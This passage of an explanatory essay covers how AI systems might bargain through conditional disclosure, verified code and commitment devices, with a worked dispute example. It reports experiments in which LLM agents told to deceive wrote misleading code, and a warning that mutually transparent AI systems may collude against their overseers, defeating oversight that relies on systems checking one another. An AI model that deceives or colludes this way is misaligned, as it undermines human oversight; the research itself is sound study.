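The settlement could also be based on r without A seeing it. For example, B could prove r in confidence to a mediator, who would announce only the settlement. Both sides would have to trust the mediator, as they would a neutral arms inspector, and this may be even harder for AI systems with no institutions in common.

Clifton and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do without one. Each system makes a copy of itself, the copies inspect each other, and they send back only the private information that the two sides need to reach a bargain. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a secure box in which the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report what each device would do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. The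 agents make all the decisions, and the box only controls what information leaves it.

*NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for inventors, using hardware that already exists. A buyer can't judge an invention's value without an explanation, but an inventor who explains it risks that the buyer will use it without paying. Both sides could instead send AI agents to examine the invention and negotiate inside a secure part of a computer chip, where outsiders can't read the data. If the hardware is fully secure, each side learns no more about the other's secrets than the result reveals.

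The last condition matters in the dispute because the result can reveal r. If the agreement gives B 30 + r/2 and B receives 45, A can work out that r is 30. The more flexible agreement reveals less, since a B that receives 35 could have any r from 10 to 35. An agreement that gave every type 50 would reveal nothing.

### AI agents that have read each other's code

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can use this kind of transparency. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked language models to predict whether each of 239 programs written by people for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with random characters. Models made more mistakes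 with programs that chose partly at random.

The researchers then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, each agent could read the other's previous program and rewrite its own. Some agents had instructions to earn as much as possible, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried most often to exploit weaknesses in the other program, and only they often wrote code meant to mislead. They didn't earn much more than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderate amounts to them.

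Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner got less encouraging results when they modelled a population in which the more successful types of agent multiply. In the prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that pursued only their own earnings always took over.

Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program could learn about its opponent in the prisoner's dilemma. Greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and a simulated population also settled on more cooperation. The classical form of program equilibrium is hard to use in practice, so *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code.

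None of these experiments tests conditional disclosure. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, the players had no private facts to trade, and the agents read short Python programs that they knew to be genuine. It is much harder to read a neural network and check that it controls the other side.

### Whether A's program is genuine

Clifton and colleagues argue that agents able to disclose conditionally and make binding commitments always have an efficient agreement available, so agents that don't disclose this way must lack at least one of these abilities. The case for expecting AI systems to withhold information therefore consists of reasons they might lack these abilities.

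One reason is that B can't easily tell whether the program A shows it is the one that will act. Suppose each side can always swap its program for one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other side. Duclaux and colleagues prove that reading programs then doesn't change the possible outcomes, at least when players don't choose their programs at random. Tests don't solve this problem, since a program can behave differently outside them. A could also show B a genuine program while a second system, which has promised nothing, waits to act.

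B doesn't need to be certain that A's promise is genuine. Suppose the device promises an even split, and an A whose promise is fake uses r to make a final offer. The table shows how confident B must be before disclosing is better than secrecy. The last column covers the case where proving r also exposes the weak point from the previous section, and an A with a fake promise attacks it.

| B's reservation value, r | B's payoff if r is secret | B's payoff if A's promise is genuine | B's payoff if it is fake | Confidence B needs | Confidence B needs if it has a weak point |
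|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 35 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 35 | 40 | 20 | 75% | 86% |
| 30 | 35 | 45 | 30 | 33% | 67% |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 40 | any | 60% |
| 50 | 50 | 55 | 50 | any | 75% |

If B must decide before it learns its own r, it needs about 52% confidence that the promise is genuine, or 76% if it has a weak point. These levels seem attainable in some settings. Some chips can already sign a statement of which program they are running, although researchers have repeatedly found ways to break their security. According to the table, the weakest types would hold back longest because they have the most to lose from a fake promise and the least to gain from a genuine one.

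If AI systems get better at checking each other's code, they may also get better at faking the code they show, and nobody seems to know which ability will grow faster.

### Whether A will reuse what it learns

*Conditional Recall* (2025) argues that parties can't credibly promise not to exploit information once they have it, and that AI systems make the problem worse because they can process and exploit it at scale. Confidentiality agreements require costly monitoring and lawsuits after the fact. Even secure hardware of the kind proposed in *NDAI Agreements* faces problems with compliance and leaks.

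Suppose r stays the same across disputes and A can make final offers in later ones. If r = 30, B gains 10 from an even split today. But if A remembers r, B gets 30 instead of 35 in each later dispute, so two more disputes cancel the gain. If r = 20, B gains only 5 today and loses 15 in the next dispute.

Copies in a box answer part of this objection, since A itself never sees the evidence. A can still work out r from the settlement if each value of r leads to a different one, but the two sides can choose terms that avoid this. Under the flexible agreement, A learns from a settlement of 35 only that r is 35 or less. A's best offer to B in the next dispute is then 35 again, so B loses nothing.

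A weak point has no similar protection after a leak, because knowing its location stays useful however the two sides divide the prize. B would need A's promise to cover every later use of the information, and would also need a way to detect a breach. A could blame a sneak attack on somebody else.

### Whether checking costs too much

Clifton and colleagues point out that some private facts may be impossible to summarise. They imagine far-future civilisations of complex AI systems whose willingness to fight depends on so many details that it can only be discovered by running simulations that take a lot of computation. Even then, it may be hard to verify that the simulated facts match the real ones.

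Whether this matters depends on how much disclosure would save. In the dispute, secrecy wastes only 6.6 on average. If checking B's proof and A's promise costs more than that in total, the two sides do better on average by keeping their secrets and sometimes fighting. This may explain why agents that could disclose would often not bother when the stakes are small.

Checking code probably doesn't cost ten times as much when the prize is ten times as large, so the objection weakens as the stakes grow. B can also prove only that r is above 35, using the certificate described earlier. That certificate saves about 5.9 of the 6.6, and checking it could cost much less than checking everything that determines r. B may therefore be able to offer it even when a full proof isn't available.

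### Whether there is time in a race

AI systems that can't yet prove anything about themselves could design successors that can. Clifton and colleagues expect that this might take time and effort, and that an agent working on transparency might fall behind its rivals. They think this is most likely early in a period when several AI systems are quickly becoming more powerful. Early systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design successors, examine an opponent's inner workings, or foresee conflicts.

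This objection concerns timing, so people could answer it by building the tools beforehand. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes commitment devices for AI agents, such as escrow payments and legal contracts, which could rely on existing human institutions or new ones made for agents. In the dispute, if A promises an even split and then learns r, it could gain at most 25 by breaking its promise and making a final offer. A deposit of slightly more than 25, which A forfeits if it breaks its promise, would therefore bind A even if B couldn't read any of its code. The holder of the deposit would need to see B's proof and A's offer, and both sides would have to trust the holder.

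Clifton and colleagues warn, however, that if agents get better at making credible commitments before they improve at the other relevant abilities, they may make more threats, and losses from conflict could rise overall.

### Whether existing designs are too opaque

DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters. Systems that different developers train separately may therefore be unable to interpret each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate in advance. If each company builds its own kind of device, an agent may also be unable to confirm that another company's device meets its conditions for disclosure.

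Developers may have good reasons not to coordinate. Some safety methods rely on AI systems checking or arguing against one another, and Duclaux and colleagues warn that these methods fail if the systems collude. Their experiments suggest that agents that know more about each other cooperate more easily, including against the people overseeing them. A developer worried about this may deliberately prevent its systems from reading one another, which would also prevent the exchange described here.

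Agents could work around some of this opacity. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program evaluates other programs by their behavior, so the two sides don't need identical devices, though they still have to agree on a settlement and a source of shared random numbers. Clifton and colleagues also suggest that two AI systems could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Because the treaty would be built into the successor, neither side would have to interpret the other's parameters. However, both would have to hand real power to the successor, and each would want to be sure the other had kept nothing back.

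### Whether commitments will clash

Even perfect proof and perfect promises would not prevent the clash described earlier, in which r is 30, A is bound to demand 70, B is bound to demand 60, and they fight. This is because, as Clifton and colleagues explain, agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

Safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2021, are a partial answer. The agents change how they would behave in a way that guarantees nobody ends up worse off than without the change, whatever they would have done. For example, two sides that would otherwise go to war over a territory could accept a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it had of winning the war. In the dispute, an even-odds lottery for the whole prize is worth 50 to each side, so A gains 10 and B gains 20 compared with fighting.

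*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows how programs could do this. Each program contains a default, which is what it would have done anyway, and a renegotiation rule. The programs first work out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the default outcome would be wasteful and both rules replace it with the same better outcome, the programs carry out the better one. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

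DiGiovanni and colleagues show that willingness to renegotiate doesn't weaken an agent's bargaining position if the agent is certain that other programs will treat a program that renegotiates the same way they would treat its default program. Renegotiation then changes the result only where both sides gain.

The two sides must still agree on the better outcome, which could restart the dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs choose from the overlap. Under similar assumptions, a side never does worse by including enough outcomes to guarantee both sides a minimum payoff. Each side's minimum is the lowest payoff it could get in any outcome where neither side can gain without the other losing.

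The minimum is valuable in some disputes and worthless in others. In one of the paper's examples, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and a third is worth 1 to each. If they can't agree, both get 0. The less favoured side still gets 1 from either of the first two slots, so both can count on at least 1 if their demands clash.

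In the dispute between A and B, however, the worst settlement either side could be pushed to is worth the same to it as a fight, so the guaranteed minimum is what each gets from fighting, 40 for A and 30 for B. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this guarantee can't be improved in general. A and B could still agree on the lottery, but they fight if A accepts only outcomes that give B at most 40 and B accepts only outcomes that give it at least 50.

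The reasoning also compares each program with the same program plus a renegotiation rule, so it doesn't rule out that agents will demand more once they have the rule. If a clash leads to a lottery worth 50 instead of a fight worth 40, A has more reason to insist on 70. This does no harm if B's program also renegotiates, but if B's program is committed to demanding 60 and has no renegotiation rule, A's tougher demand leads to the fight that the rule was meant to prevent.
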